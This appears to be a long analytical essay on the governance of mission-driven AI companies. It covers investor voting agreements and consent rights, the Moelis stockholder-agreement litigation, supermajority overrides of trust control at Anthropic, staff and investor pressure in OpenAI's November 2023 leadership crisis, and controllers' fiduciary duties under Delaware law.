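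The value of a consent right depends on the remedy for breaching it. In 2010 the Court of Chancery declined to cancel promissory notes that ION Geophysical had issued without an investor's required consent. The court thought that money could compensate the investor, and that cancelling the notes might make the company insolvent. The model charter now offers optional wording that makes any act without the required consent void from the start, and courts have since enforced similar wording.

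A drag-along clause obliges the remaining stockholders to join in a sale of the company once certain parties have approved it. NVCA's model leaves open whose approval is needed. It could be holders of a set percentage of the preferred stock, possibly along with holders of a majority of the founders' and managers' common stock, and possibly the board. The other stockholders must then vote for the sale or sell a matching proportion of their shares, and must give up their right to have a court appraise the stock. They may also promise not to sue. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held that investors can enforce that promise, except against claims of intentional wrongdoing. NVCA describes the usual aim as preventing a small minority from holding up a sale that most stockholders want, not as letting investors force one through alone.

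For a mission-driven company, a drag-along clause may be the most dangerous of these terms. It lets investors end the guardians' control without removing any directors, because the company's buyer chooses a new board. The model covers every share that carries a vote for directors, so a trust that signed it might have to vote its special stock in favour of the sale, but one that never signed would keep whatever vote the charter gave it.

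### An investor with 15 per cent of the votes

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares with one vote each, and all stockholders elect the directors together. The founder holds 400 shares of common stock, and employees and early backers hold 350. An investor holds 150 shares of preferred stock, and two smaller funds hold the remaining 100. The founder, the investor and the two funds have signed a voting agreement that lets the investor designate one director and the founder two.

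Removing a director takes 501 votes. The investor is 351 votes short of removing either of the founder's directors, and it has promised not to try. Without the agreement, the other stockholders could remove the investor's own director, because they hold 850 votes. But the founder and the two funds have promised not to vote for removal, which leaves only the employees and early backers, whose 350 votes are too few to remove anyone. If the investor wants to remove its own director, it can call on the votes of all 650 shares covered by the agreement.

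The investor therefore depends more on other shareholders signing the agreement than on its own votes. Its director is safe as long as no more than 500 shares are outside the agreement. If the founder sold 200 shares to someone not bound by it, 550 shares would be outside, enough to remove the investor's director. To prevent this, the model requires every buyer to sign before the company recognises the transfer.

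The founder might try to enlarge the board instead. The founder and the employees together have 750 votes, enough to amend the bylaws and add four seats. But if the charter requires a majority of the preferred stock to consent to any bylaw change, the investor can block the amendment, because its 150 shares, though only 15 per cent of all the votes, make up 60 per cent of the preferred stock.

The same investor would have much less influence over directors whom a mission trust elects through its own class of stock. The investor could stop the company from adding seats or changing the charter, but it could not remove those directors or stop the trust from removing them.

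### What the contracts cannot do

A voting agreement cannot create votes that the charter does not give. In the seven-seat company described earlier, the three funds could sign a contract to remove one of the trust's directors without cause, but it would have no effect because they have no vote on that seat. The agreement would cover that seat only if the trust signed it too. NVCA's drafters warn that the agreement must not contradict the class votes in the charter.

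An investor also cannot rely on the director it designates to vote as instructed, because directors owe fiduciary duties, such as loyalty, to the company and all its stockholders. But NVCA points out that a stockholder may generally use a consent right in its own economic interest. Investors who want a dependable veto therefore prefer to hold it as stockholders.

The model voting agreement also ends when the company first sells its shares to the public through underwriters, or when someone buys the company. An investor that sells its shares before then cannot transfer its right to a board seat along with them. The rights that the charter gives a class of shares last until the charter's own terms end them or the stockholders amend it.

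A promise to vote for a director's removal does not itself remove the director. A director who stops attending meetings without resigning remains in office until the stockholders properly vote to remove them. If the other directors treat the seat as empty and fill it, they may appoint someone who has no right to it.

### Promises made by the company itself

An investor or founder may want the company to promise what its board will do, as well as wanting the votes of other stockholders. Ken Moelis obtained such promises in a contract when he took his investment bank public in 2014. He had 96.8 per cent of the votes at the time, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026), but the contract kept him in control of the board even after his stake fell below half. A pension fund that had bought shares in November 2014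 sued in March 2023.

The fund relied on the board's authority under section 141(a) to manage the company. The company replied that every contract limits what a board can do. A board that signs an exclusive supply contract cannot buy elsewhere, and a loan agreement may forbid dividends, yet nobody thinks these contracts are unlawful.

Vice Chancellor Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, answered that courts can tell a commercial contract from an arrangement for governing the company. Sidley's *A Reminder of Board Primacy* (2024) lists the factors he considered, such as whether the parties were company insiders, whether the contract dealt with how they used corporate power, and whether there was a real commercial exchange behind it. Moelis's agreement was with his own company, had no commercial exchange behind it and gave the board no way to end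 it. Laster then applied the test from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), which is whether the contract removes, in a very substantial way, the directors' duty to use their own best judgement.

The fund had brought a facial challenge, so it had to show that the terms could never operate lawfully. It won on most of them.

| Term | What it required | Ruling in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Moelis's written consent before 18 kinds of board action | Invalid |
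| Board size | No more than 11 seats | Invalid |
| Recommendation | The board had to urge stockholders to elect his candidates | Invalid |
| Vacancies | The board had to replace a departing designee with another | Invalid |
| Committees | His designees had to have a proportionate share of each committee | Invalid |
| Designation | He could name candidates for a majority of the seats | Valid on its face |
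| Nomination | The board had to nominate those candidates | Valid on its face |
| Efforts | The company had to make reasonable efforts to help them win and stay in office | Valid on its face |

Laster considered the 18 approval rights together and concluded that with them in place "the Board is not really a board". He left open whether a shorter list would be lawful. On the board seats, he held that the company could agree to put Moelis's candidates on the ballot, but the directors had to remain free to recommend someone else.

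Most of the problem was that Moelis had put these rights in a stockholder agreement. Laster noted that Moelis could have obtained the vast majority of them through the charter, or through preferred stock with special votes. Goodwin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024) suggested that a charter could also incorporate the terms of a stockholder agreement by reference, which would make them easier to amend. The ruling worried lawyers because many other companies had similar contracts, and Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents and What's Next* (2024) predicted that it would encourage more challenges.

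### The new statute and the appeal

The Delaware legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the General Corporation Law, effective 1 August 2024 (Potter Anderson, *Delaware Corporate Law 2024 Year in Review*). The section applies "notwithstanding" section 141(a), and Laster describes it as broadly validating agreements like Moelis's. It did not apply to lawsuits already pending, so the Moelis appeal continued under the old law.

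On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's judgment in an opinion by Justice Traynor (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The fund lost because it had sued too late. The doctrine of laches bars a claimant who delays unreasonably, and the court measured the delay against a three-year limit that began when the parties signed the agreement in 2014. The court rejected Laster's view that the agreement was a continuing violation, which would have made the claim timely (Saul Ewing, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*). The court also cancelled a $6 million award of legal fees.

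Before it could apply laches, the court had to decide whether the terms were void or merely voidable. A void act can never be made valid, however long it goes unchallenged, whereas a voidable one stands unless someone challenges it successfully and in time. *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) sets out the test that an act is void only if the company could not have lawfully achieved the same result in any way. Moelis's company could have put the terms in its charter, so they were at most voidable. Laster, who has to apply the new test, calls it "the doctrine of hypothetical legal significance", because a company can benefit from a charter amendment it never made. He nonetheless welcomes the change, since one void act can undermine the validity of many later ones.

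Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court did not decide whether the terms had violated section 141(a) and avoided ruling on the new statute. The court therefore neither approved nor rejected Laster's reasoning about contracts and boards. That reasoning now matters less in practice, because section 122(18) covers newer contracts and laches protects many older ones. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) predicts that facial challenges will become harder to bring.

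Under section 122(18), a company can promise a current or prospective stockholder not to take a particular action, or to get someone's consent first. It could agree to keep its board at seven seats, to recommend an investor's candidate, or to leave the chief executive in place unless the investor approves a dismissal. But a promise is unenforceable against the company if it conflicts with the charter or would be unlawful even as a charter term. The directors' fiduciary duties still apply, so a stockholder may challenge the decision to sign such a contract or the way the board carries it out.

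Some rights still have to be in the charter. A contract cannot give one class of stock the exclusive power to elect certain directors and therefore to remove them without cause. It also cannot raise the vote the statute requires for removal, or transfer seats to investors if the charter assigns them to a trust.

A contract can, however, make the trust's power less useful. Suppose that, before the trust had elected its fourth director, the board of the seven-seat company signed a contract requiring the largest fund's consent to dismiss the chief executive. The trust could later replace all four of its directors, but the contract would still bind the company. Goosehead's owners had consent rights over the hiring and dismissal of senior officers until a settlement, which Laster approved in June 2026, removed those rights. The settlement also let the board act without the owners' consent where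 it reasonably determined that its fiduciary duties required this. Founders who want a trust to have real control could ask for a similar exception, or give the trust's stock a consent right over any such contract.

### A supermajority override

Consent rights let investors block changes, but they do not help if the guardians themselves are the problem. A supermajority override does, because it lets stockholders with a very large share of the votes change or end the guardians' special right without the guardians' consent. The override is a compromise, since it gives investors a remedy but requires far more support than an ordinary majority.

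An override in Delaware needs careful drafting, because a clause that only set a high vote for charter amendments would leave in place the trust's class vote under section 242(b)(2). Drafters can avoid this by writing the terms of the trust's stock from the start so that its power ends or changes once enough stockholders vote for that. At Anthropic, Morley and colleagues explain, the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company all follow the same amendment procedures, so a power ended in one document cannot survive in another.

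An override leaves the directors in place until investors vote separately to replace them. In the seven-seat company, the funds would have to vote to end the trust's special right before they could use their ordinary votes to replace the four directors. The existing board would continue to run the company while the funds organised both votes, so an override is more useful against a long decline than in a sudden crisis.

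AI Lab Watch argues that a few large investors, possibly including Amazon and Google, might reach the threshold for an override at Anthropic. It adds that investors might never have to vote, because trustees who know they could lose their power may avoid doing anything the investors dislike. How far this applies to Anthropic depends on its actual thresholds and who holds the votes.

Defenders can reply that a high threshold requires broad agreement. If an override needs 85 per cent of the votes, any group with more than 15 per cent can block it. But how many shareholders must agree depends on how the shares are divided. The funds in the seven-seat company hold 400, 300 and 200 of the 1,000 votes, and the trust holds 100. With a two-thirds threshold, the two largest funds could override the trust alone. At 75 per cent they would also need the smallest fund, so any one of the three could block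 the override. Above 90 per cent, the funds could not override the trust without its votes.

The same threshold can also become easier to meet over time. If the largest fund bought out the other two, it would hold 900 votes and could meet any override threshold up to 90 per cent by itself. Founders could guard against this by requiring approval from a minimum number of unrelated stockholders as well as a percentage of the votes. They would then have to stop a large holder from splitting its stake among companies it controls.

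Even broad agreement among investors is weak evidence that the trustees are wrong. Three funds may vote together just because they would all profit from dropping a costly safety policy. Agreement is stronger evidence if employees and founders hold enough shares to block the vote, since some of them may care about the mission, but they also stand to gain from a higher share price.

Morley and colleagues made Anthropic's threshold rise over time because they expected its technology to become more powerful. Investors could use the same forecast to argue against a rising threshold, because as the technology advanced, a mistaken trustee could do more harm and would be harder to override.

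An override is also a drastic remedy when trustees are merely idle, since it may end a power that better trustees would have used well. Anthropic's trust agreement provides a narrower remedy. It allows the company, and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, to enforce the trust's terms. Stockholders could use it to try to make the trustees do their job while leaving them their power.

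## The view that staff and funders decide in practice: OpenAI in November 2023

An override lets investors act against guardians by voting. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors had no vote on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company. Yet they got the chief executive reinstated five days after the board dismissed him, and most of the directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats. Several legal scholars conclude that the right to choose directors may matter less than the ability to withdraw labour, money or computing power that the company cannot do without.

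### Tallarita's argument

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard Law School professor, made an early version of the argument in the Harvard Business Review in December 2023. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he thinks a company that is serious about a social purpose must constrain both its investors and its executives, which traditional corporate governance does not do. OpenAI tried to do this by placing its business under a nonprofit, but Tallarita expects even inventive structures to have difficulty restraining the profit motive. He calls the result "amoral drift", a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales.

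Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, could not outvote the nonprofit's directors, but it could hire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleagues. According to Matteo Gatti's review for Jotwell, Tallarita compares hiring them to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A company's charter cannot stop people from leaving for another employer and taking their knowledge with them.

Tallarita also doubts that stricter drafting would solve the problem, because investors would avoid a company that completely ruled out pursuing profit and prefer rivals that left the question open. OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised billions of dollars under unusual structures. This seems to be evidence against his view, but it would support his view if investors put in money because they expected the limits on profit to fail.

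He recommends that AI companies look for ways to make safety profitable and choose directors who see the risks differently from AI developers, a quality he calls "cognitive distance". He suspects that the board that dismissed Altman lacked enough of this distance because many of its members were AI experts. But he does not expect any board to control a catastrophic risk. Corporate law deals with unforeseen events by giving someone the final say over the company's assets, which does not help if the asset is an AI system that nobody can switch off. He therefore wants governments to impose controls like those on nuclear proliferation.

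A Harvard Law Review chapter, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), traces the pressure for profit at OpenAI to its staff and its supplier of computing power. Hart and Zingales had traced such pressure to small stockholders in public companies. Each stockholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the outcome, so they sell to a bidder who promises more profit by dropping the company's social commitments. Boards then drop the commitments themselves to avoid being taken over. OpenAI had no such stockholders, but its staff and computing supplier held claims on its future profits. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any stockholder does, and they can also halt the company's work. OpenAI could hardly have avoided creating them, because young companies rarely have enough cash to pay scarce staff and suppliers without offering equity.

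### Five days in November

OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. The board could hire and dismiss the chief executive. Because the directors chose their own successors, a majority could also remove a director.

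Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner used both powers against Altman. They voted on 16 November, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, a summary of evidence from a later trial. On Friday 17 November they announced that he was no longer chief executive or a director. In a public statement, quoted in Futurism's *Under Oath*, they said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as the board's chair, and he resigned from the company that day.

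Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. During these days Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad". She replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026). By Monday the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a technology executive from outside the company.

Microsoft announced on Monday 20 November that Altman would lead a new AI team there. OpenAI's staff were signing a letter that threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for all of them. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, report that 700 of 770 employees, about 91 per cent, threatened to leave. The summary of Murati's evidence gives more than 750 signatures, and the totals may differ because people continued to sign. Sutskever, who had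 voted to dismiss Altman, also signed.

Many of the staff also had money at stake. Outside investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier in the year. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have sold for about $2.8 million. After the dismissal, the prospective buyers began to pull out, and some existing investors considered valuing their holdings at zero. The sale eventually closed in February 2024, with the investment firm Thrive Capital as the buyer.

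Microsoft was central to the negotiations over Altman's return. By Tuesday night the two sides had agreed that he would come back as chief executive. According to a Financial Times column, three directors quit: Toner, McCauley and Sutskever. D'Angelo stayed. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* says that two of the three directors who dismissed Altman resigned, a count that apparently leaves out Sutskever. The first new directors were Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

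Nobody removed the departing directors in the strict sense used here, although Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, describes them as "removed and replaced". Microsoft, the other investors and the staff had no vote on any of the four seats, so the directors would leave only if they agreed to resign. Because the board appointed its own members, they also had to help choose their successors.

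That gave the outgoing directors something to bargain with. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not immediately get theirs back, and the agreement provided for an independent inquiry. Altman rejoined the board in 2024. According to Weiss, Musk later alleged in a lawsuit that Altman had picked some of the new directors with Microsoft's approval. If so, the outgoing directors got less than the formal terms suggest.

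### What the people involved said later

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the inquiry. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that they had believed the dismissal would ease management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company, and that they had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

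Sworn testimony in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI provided more detail. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that a federal judge dismissed the case after a three-week trial in 2026. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. She said the board acted because of a pattern of behaviour that included problems with honesty, not because of any single event. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) also report her saying that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

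McCauley described "a culture of lying" and said the directors were not confident that they had the information they needed, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud*. Sutskever had been considering his concerns for about a year before the vote, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Murati complained that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. She also accused him of sometimes deceiving her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

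Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Quartz (2026) reports that he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and testified that the directors had given him little explanation beyond saying he had not been forthcoming. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said nobody had ever given him a clear reason for the dismissal. He suggested there might have been some jealousy on the board, according to *Altman takes the stand, calls Musk’s departure a morale boost*.

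All these witnesses had an interest in how people understood the dispute. Altman was a defendant, Nadella's company had tried to hire him, and the former directors were defending their own decision. Murati's evidence is useful because she confirmed some of the directors' complaints even though she had also discussed Altman's return with him during the crisis. But Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documents the board relied on, so Murati's account and the directors' accounts partly repeat the same material.

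The accounts differ less over whether safety was involved than the public debate might suggest. Fried and Reiter say that the directors apparently acted partly for safety reasons, while WilmerHale's findings suggest that they did not. McCauley's testimony connects these two accounts. The nonprofit's mission was to see that very powerful AI benefited humanity, and she expected the stakes to rise. A board that depends on its chief executive for information cannot oversee safety well if it does not trust what he tells it, even if it has no complaint about a particular product.

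### Why the threat worked

A threat to leave can move a board only if the people making it are believable, act together, and can do serious harm before the board can replace them. The people who threatened to leave OpenAI met all three conditions.

| Who | What they could withdraw | Why the board had to take it seriously |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Labour | About nine in ten threatened to leave, and Microsoft had promised them jobs |
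| Microsoft | Computing power and further money | OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's servers |
| Other investors | The planned purchase of staff shares | Employees stood to lose large sums |
| Altman | His influence with staff and investors | He already had somewhere else to go |

People who threaten to resign usually risk their income, but Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. The staff still had a reason to stay, since their shares would have been worth little if everyone left, so the directors could have suspected a bluff. But investors were already considering writing their stakes down to zero, and the less the shares were worth without Altman, the less the staff had to lose by leaving.

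Not everyone who signed the letter did so for Altman's sake or for money. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who worked on AI safety, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She saw Altman's return as the best way to hold OpenAI together.

Her reasoning helps explain how support for the letter could grow so quickly. Suppose 200 of the 770 employees would leave over Altman in any case, and each of the other 570 would leave only if they expected most of their colleagues to go. If those 570 believe the company will survive, they stay and it survives. If they believe it will collapse, all 770 leave and it collapses. A public letter can move the company from the first outcome to the second without changing anyone's opinion of Altman, because each signature gives the remaining staff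 another reason to think their colleagues will leave.

The speed of the threat also mattered. Weiss explains that venture capital firms often influence a company by investing in stages and asking for changes before the next payment. A company with money in the bank then has months to look for other investors. OpenAI's directors had only a few days, which was too little time to replace several hundred specialists. They would also have had trouble finding another supplier of computing power. According to the Harvard Law Review chapter, Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft did not have to make that threat, because both sides knew how much OpenAI depended on it.

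Even completely sincere guardians may give in to pressure of this kind. Weiss shows why with the example of a guardian who cares only about a product's net value to society. The company could add a safety feature worth 10 units, but its investor threatens to withdraw all funding unless the company releases the product immediately without the feature. Losing the funding would close the company, an outcome with a value of zero.

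| Value without the feature | Value with it | Guardian's choice without the threat | Guardian's choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release; the company closes | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | No release; the company closes | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without it | 10 |

In the last row, the guardian gives in because a worse product is still better for society than no product. The investor gets its way without bribing or deceiving anyone. Only a guardian prepared to lose the company would hold out, and Weiss thinks such a guardian would harm society by blocking products whose benefits outweigh their risks.

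Toner may have been willing to hold out. After the dismissal, OpenAI executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025), Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but thought it was definitely not true then.

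Directors who accept that answer will not fear closure. In Weiss's example, nobody makes the product if the company closes. But if OpenAI's staff had left and taken up Microsoft's offer, many of them would probably have continued the same work there, with no nonprofit in control. For a director worried about powerful AI, this could be worse than having Altman back. The offer therefore weakened the case for holding out and also made the staff's threat more believable.

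### Could a better-prepared board have held out?

Some observers think the crisis mainly showed how badly this board handled a dismissal. Sutskever said the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Business Standard notes that the directors seem to have thought little about who would succeed Altman, since they appointed one interim chief executive and then hurried to find another. Witnesses at the trial accused the board of following bad legal advice. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, reports that outside experts were more inclined to blame poor governance. A commentary from the business school IMD adds that handling the dismissal clumsily did not make the directors wrong.

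Better preparation could have weakened the threat. If the directors had given the staff specific examples of Altman's conduct, some employees might have supported the dismissal, or at least waited. A permanent successor whom the staff respected would have given people like Campbell a reason to think that OpenAI could survive. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, had its candidate ready when it moved to replace Novo Nordisk's chair.

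The directors could also have spoken to Microsoft in advance, but Microsoft might have warned Altman. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that they had told almost nobody because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them once he found out. A board in this position has to choose between keeping its plan secret and building support for it. OpenAI's directors kept theirs secret, which gave them surprise but left them with few allies when the news came out.

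The directors could have prepared more without telling outsiders, by writing a fuller public explanation, finding a willing successor and agreeing what to do if staff threatened to leave. That agreement may have mattered most, because one of the four directors changed sides within days. The Harvard Law Review chapter speculates that the nonprofit's directors were too far from daily work at the company to sense how staff and Microsoft would react. More regular contact with employees might have warned them.

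But no explanation would have changed the staff's financial interest in the share sale or OpenAI's need for Microsoft's servers. Microsoft would still have had reason to hire the people on whom its investment depended. A better-prepared board might have persuaded enough employees to stay to make the rest of the threat manageable. This would have been much harder if the board had decided to delay a profitable product for years, because explaining that decision clearly would have shown staff that their shares were about to lose value.

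The case is weak evidence that staff can always reverse a board's decision, because few companies combine the conditions present at OpenAI. Its staff had valuable shares and a popular leader to rally around, and a large company was ready to employ all of them at once. The case is better evidence that a board cannot rely on its legal powers alone when all these conditions are present, as they may be at other leading AI developers.

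Fried and Reiter conclude instead that guardians can do too much as well as too little. In their view, OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the investors and may have made the company less safe, because Murati, Sutskever and other researchers with a reputation for concern about safety eventually left to start competing companies. This is hard to test, since nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed if the board had kept Altman on or if the dismissal had succeeded. But their account does show that the directors could put the whole company at risk in an afternoon but could not run it afterwards without the people they had alarmed.

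### Changing the incentives to resist

Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether what happened at OpenAI could happen at Anthropic. According to TIME, he told them it could not. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its trust, thought it could. Her answer is more convincing on staff resistance, because a different legal structure may make a sudden dismissal less likely but does not prevent employees from leaving.

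One way to reduce the pressure is to pay staff differently. The Harvard Law Review chapter considers giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Staff would lose money if they forced out directors and the company became less safe. But safety is hard to measure, and some harms may take decades to appear, while such share awards typically run for three years. The chapter also considers paying staff in cash raised by selling bonds that the company would not have to repay if it met its social goals. Staff would have less to gain from higher profits, but few investors may be willing to buy the bonds.

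Others have proposed that executives and staff promise in advance not to fight the board. In public discussions of Anthropic's governance, people concerned about AI safety have suggested that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, tell staff that he would not manoeuvre aggressively against the board or the trust if they tried to remove him, and that staff should not join efforts to undermine the board's legal power. Supporters think this would bind him to some extent even without a contract, because much of his influence comes from the staff's loyalty. If he later campaigned against the board, employees would remember that he had told them not to take part.

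Outsiders could not check a promise he made only inside the company, so a public statement would be stronger. Even a public one would be hard to enforce, because courts do not order people to keep working for an employer, and California, where both companies are based, generally refuses to enforce promises not to join a competitor. A pledge could still discourage executives from recruiting signatures or negotiating a mass move to an investor while the board was deciding what to do. That would slow the kind of coordination that defeated OpenAI's directors.

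A similar promise from the main investor might do more. If Microsoft had agreed beforehand not to offer jobs to OpenAI's whole workforce during a dispute with the board, staff would have had to find new employers one by one. But an investor would probably want something in return, and agreements between companies not to hire each other's staff can break competition law.

A broad pledge could also protect a board that was making a serious mistake. Employees often know more about the company than its directors, and some of those who resist may be trying to save the mission. A narrower pledge would avoid part of this problem by leaving staff free to criticise a decision, report wrongdoing and resign as individuals. Executives would promise not to organise a mass departure or threaten one to make directors step down.

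## The view that enforcement by courts and attorneys general is what constrains removal

Courts can reverse an invalid removal and can sometimes make the people behind a valid one pay for the harm it causes, though no court would have ordered OpenAI's staff to stay in November 2023. Those who look to the law for oversight therefore argue that a right to remove directors matters only to the extent that an outsider can enforce it. If trustees use their power over a board to help a friend's business, or never use it at all, the wording of the charter makes no difference unless someone takes them to court. That person needs standing (the legal right to bring the claim), money, and a reason to spend it.

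| Who can sue | Over what | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|
| A stockholder, a director, or an officer whose title is in dispute | Whether an election, removal or resignation was valid | Declare who holds the office |
| A stockholder | Whether directors or a controlling stockholder breached their fiduciary duties | Block or undo the action, or award damages |
| Holders of at least 2 per cent of a public benefit corporation's shares (often less if it is listed) | Whether its directors balanced profit against the public benefit and the interests of people affected | Mainly order the directors to act differently |
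| A state attorney general | Whether a charity's directors misused its assets or neglected its purpose | Recover assets, change how the charity operates or, in some states, remove directors |

Employees and customers cannot bring any of these claims unless they also hold shares or one of the offices listed.

### The duties of those who remove directors

Most stockholders are allowed to vote for selfish reasons. An investor can vote to remove a capable director because it wants a bigger dividend, and nobody can sue over the motive. A controlling stockholder, who has enough votes to decide the matter alone, has less freedom to vote this way.

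*In re Sears Hometown* is the Delaware case that deals most directly with this. Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores was a retailer with two businesses, Hometown and Outlet, and Hometown was doing badly. In 2019 a committee of independent directors planned to liquidate the Hometown business. Edward Lampert, the investor who controlled the company, thought this would destroy value. Acting by written consent, he changed the bylaws so that the board could approve a liquidation only by a very large majority in two separate votes. He also removed two directors who supported the plan. He then bought out the other stockholders, some of whom sued.

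Vice Chancellor Laster ruled in January 2024 that a controlling stockholder who votes to "change the status quo" owes fiduciary duties. According to Young Conaway's *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2024), such a controller must not intentionally harm the company or its minority stockholders, or act with gross negligence. Directors have a higher duty because they must actively promote the company's interests. A controller who only votes against a merger or refuses to sell its shares does not change the status quo, and is generally free to act in its own interest.

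Laster judged Lampert's conduct by enhanced scrutiny, a test of medium strictness. Lampert had to show that he had acted in good faith and on reasonable grounds to protect a legitimate interest, and that his response was reasonable. The most lenient test is the business judgement rule, under which a court accepts almost any informed, honest and disinterested decision. The strictest is entire fairness, under which defendants usually have to prove that both the price and the process were fair.

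Lampert passed because Laster accepted that he had honestly seen the liquidation as a threat to the company and its stockholders, and that his response was limited. He had left most of the board in place, and the directors could still liquidate Hometown if enough of them agreed. But Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* reports that the court found the buyout was not entirely fair, although the minority had lost far less than they claimed.

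Dechert notes that Laster's ruling did not decide which test applies when a controller acts on a "clear day", meaning with no threat in view. The Delaware Supreme Court had not reviewed his reasoning by March 2025, when the Court of Chancery was still dealing with a request for an early appeal, according to Midpage's *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2025).

It is also unclear how the test would apply to a mission trust. Suppose the trust in the seven-seat company removes one of its four directors for supporting the release of a profitable but dangerous product, and the funds sue. The trust has only 10 per cent of the votes overall, but it elects most of the board, so a court would probably treat it as a controller. The trust could not say, as Lampert could, that it was protecting the value of everyone's shares, because the removal would probably reduce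 profits. If the company were a public benefit corporation, the trust could argue that protecting the benefit named in the charter was a legitimate interest. That argument seems good, but *Sears Hometown* involved an ordinary company and did not test it.

### What Delaware changed in 2025

In March 2025 Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which rewrote section 144 of the General Corporation Law, on transactions in which directors or controllers have a personal interest. The new section defines a controlling stockholder as anyone with a majority of the votes, at least a third of the votes plus enough managerial authority to have equivalent power, or the right to choose a majority of the directors. A trust can therefore be a controlling stockholder even if its shares are worth almost nothing, and both Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation seem to fit the definition.

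SB 21 protects controlling stockholders from damages for carelessness. Under *Sears Hometown*, a controller who removed directors with gross negligence might have had to compensate the minority. A court can still block a careless act, but it can award damages only for disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit. Trustees therefore have less reason to fear that investors will sue them over an honest mistake, though they could still be liable for intentionally harming the company.

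SB 21 also gives controllers a safe harbour for most deals with their own company if a committee of disinterested directors approves the deal in good faith. Controllers sometimes remove directors shortly before proposing such a deal, as Lampert did, although the removal is not itself such a deal. Under SB 21, the fact that a controller nominated or elected a director is not by itself evidence that the director lacks independence. A controller can therefore replace unhelpful directors and seek approval from their successors, and a stockholder who objects will need other evidence that the successors are not independent. This makes the power to remove directors more valuable to a controller who wants to profit from it.

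### Boards that resist removal

Directors who expect to lose their seats may change the rules before stockholders can vote. In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971), the board brought the annual meeting forward by about a month and moved it to a small town in New York state, which left dissident stockholders less time to campaign. The statute and the bylaws allowed both changes. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the original date anyway, because "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible".

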